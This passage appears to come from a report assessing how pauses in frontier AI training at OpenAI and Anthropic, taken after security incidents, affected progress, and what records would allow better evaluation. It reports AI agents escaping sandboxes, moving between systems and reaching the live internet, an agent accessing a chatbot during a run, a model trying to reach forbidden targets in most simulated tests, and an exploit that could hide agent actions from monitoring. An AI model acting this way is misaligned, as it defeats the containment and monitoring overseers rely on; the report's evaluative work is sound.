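OpenAI used the summer pause to isolate tasks that run untrusted code, remove shared services that might be vulnerable, and extend its monitoring, which had concentrated on the runs it considered most dangerous. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

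The September incident showed that these changes were not enough. According to Mediafax, the monitoring system detected the agent's access to the chatbot after about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, staff should pause an activity if they cannot rule out a highest-priority alert within 30 minutes. The September alert may have been lower priority, since OpenAI found that its system had underrated some similar cases.

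OpenAI's tests during the September pause were more thorough. Its agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the internet. In some tests, they escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. OpenAI says it repaired the weaknesses before it resumed training, and it now trains its most advanced models without internet access. In a separate review, METR and the safety group Redwood Research found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

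These are real improvements, but an evaluator should credit the pause only with what it made possible. OpenAI could have searched for weaknesses while training continued, but its models would have kept running in environments with the same gaps. The pause therefore mainly prevented incidents during the repairs and perhaps made the repairs faster. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of simulated tests, while Astra never did. These are different models, so the improvement may have come from training that OpenAI had planned long before the pause.

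The new safeguards also slow research after the pause has ended. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, one chip in six would go to monitoring, so 12 weeks of monitored work would lose as much compute as a two-week halt to the same work. The added loss is smaller for runs that OpenAI already monitored, but it continues for as long as the rule is in force. Training without internet access could also make it harder to teach models to work with live websites. Attributing all of these effects to the pause would overestimate its effect, because the safeguards are a separate throttle that OpenAI could have introduced without a pause.

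### Judging each case

| Case | Scale | Persistence | Reversibility | Measurability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause | Up to two weeks for its latest models | Unknown, with recovery plausible | Training resumed, with lasting safeguards | Too small for public scores |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest run | Up to 39 days for later versions of Astra | Depends on those later versions | Restarted on August 28 | Needs the planned start date |
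| OpenAI's September pause | Up to 11 days, plus any work lost with the abandoned run | The lost work could prolong the delay | Other training resumed, but not the abandoned run | Too small for public scores |
| Anthropic's paused environments | Several weeks for part of its reinforcement learning | Unknown | Easy if the environments can be made safe | Best tested on the skills they taught |
| Anthropic's postponed training | About six weeks for one model | Depends on later models | Can start whenever Anthropic chooses | Needs internal schedules |

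The scale column refers to each company's own frontier. The effect on the industry's frontier is unknown because nobody has published comparable scores for the models rivals were using internally at the time.

There is some evidence that OpenAI could recover the time it lost. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, despite the restrictions. Researchers were evidently still able to try many ideas, which they could use in later runs. OpenAI's computing power had also grown considerably since 2025, which may explain some of the increase. The count also doesn't show whether the experiments were useful, or whether researchers had replaced large, informative runs with many small ones.

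Anthropic's case is similar. Judging by the speed-up METR measured, pausing the environments did not prevent rapid progress overall, but progress might have been faster without the pause. Anthropic's later postponement is better documented in one respect, because the company announced both the original month and the new one. An evaluator can at least check whether training starts in January.

### The missing data

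The companies could have made a much better evaluation possible by preserving a few records and giving them to an outside evaluator:

- The training schedule and compute plan from before each incident, including the planned start of OpenAI's largest run and the planned release date of Astra.
- Daily records of the chips assigned to each model and activity, with security testing listed separately, and the times at which each workload stopped and restarted.
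- Scores for internal models shortly before the pause and regularly after it, on the same tests and with the same harness.
- The age of the run that OpenAI abandoned in September, and how much of its work the replacement could use.
- The share of Anthropic's reinforcement learning that took place in the paused environments, and scores on the skills they taught.
- The cost of the new monitoring, and a comparison of similar models trained with and without internet access.
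- Results from the same escape tests before and after the security changes, using the same models.

Preserving the plans is most urgent, because managers revise them as soon as a pause begins. An evaluator could still reconstruct much of the rest months later from logs and saved models.
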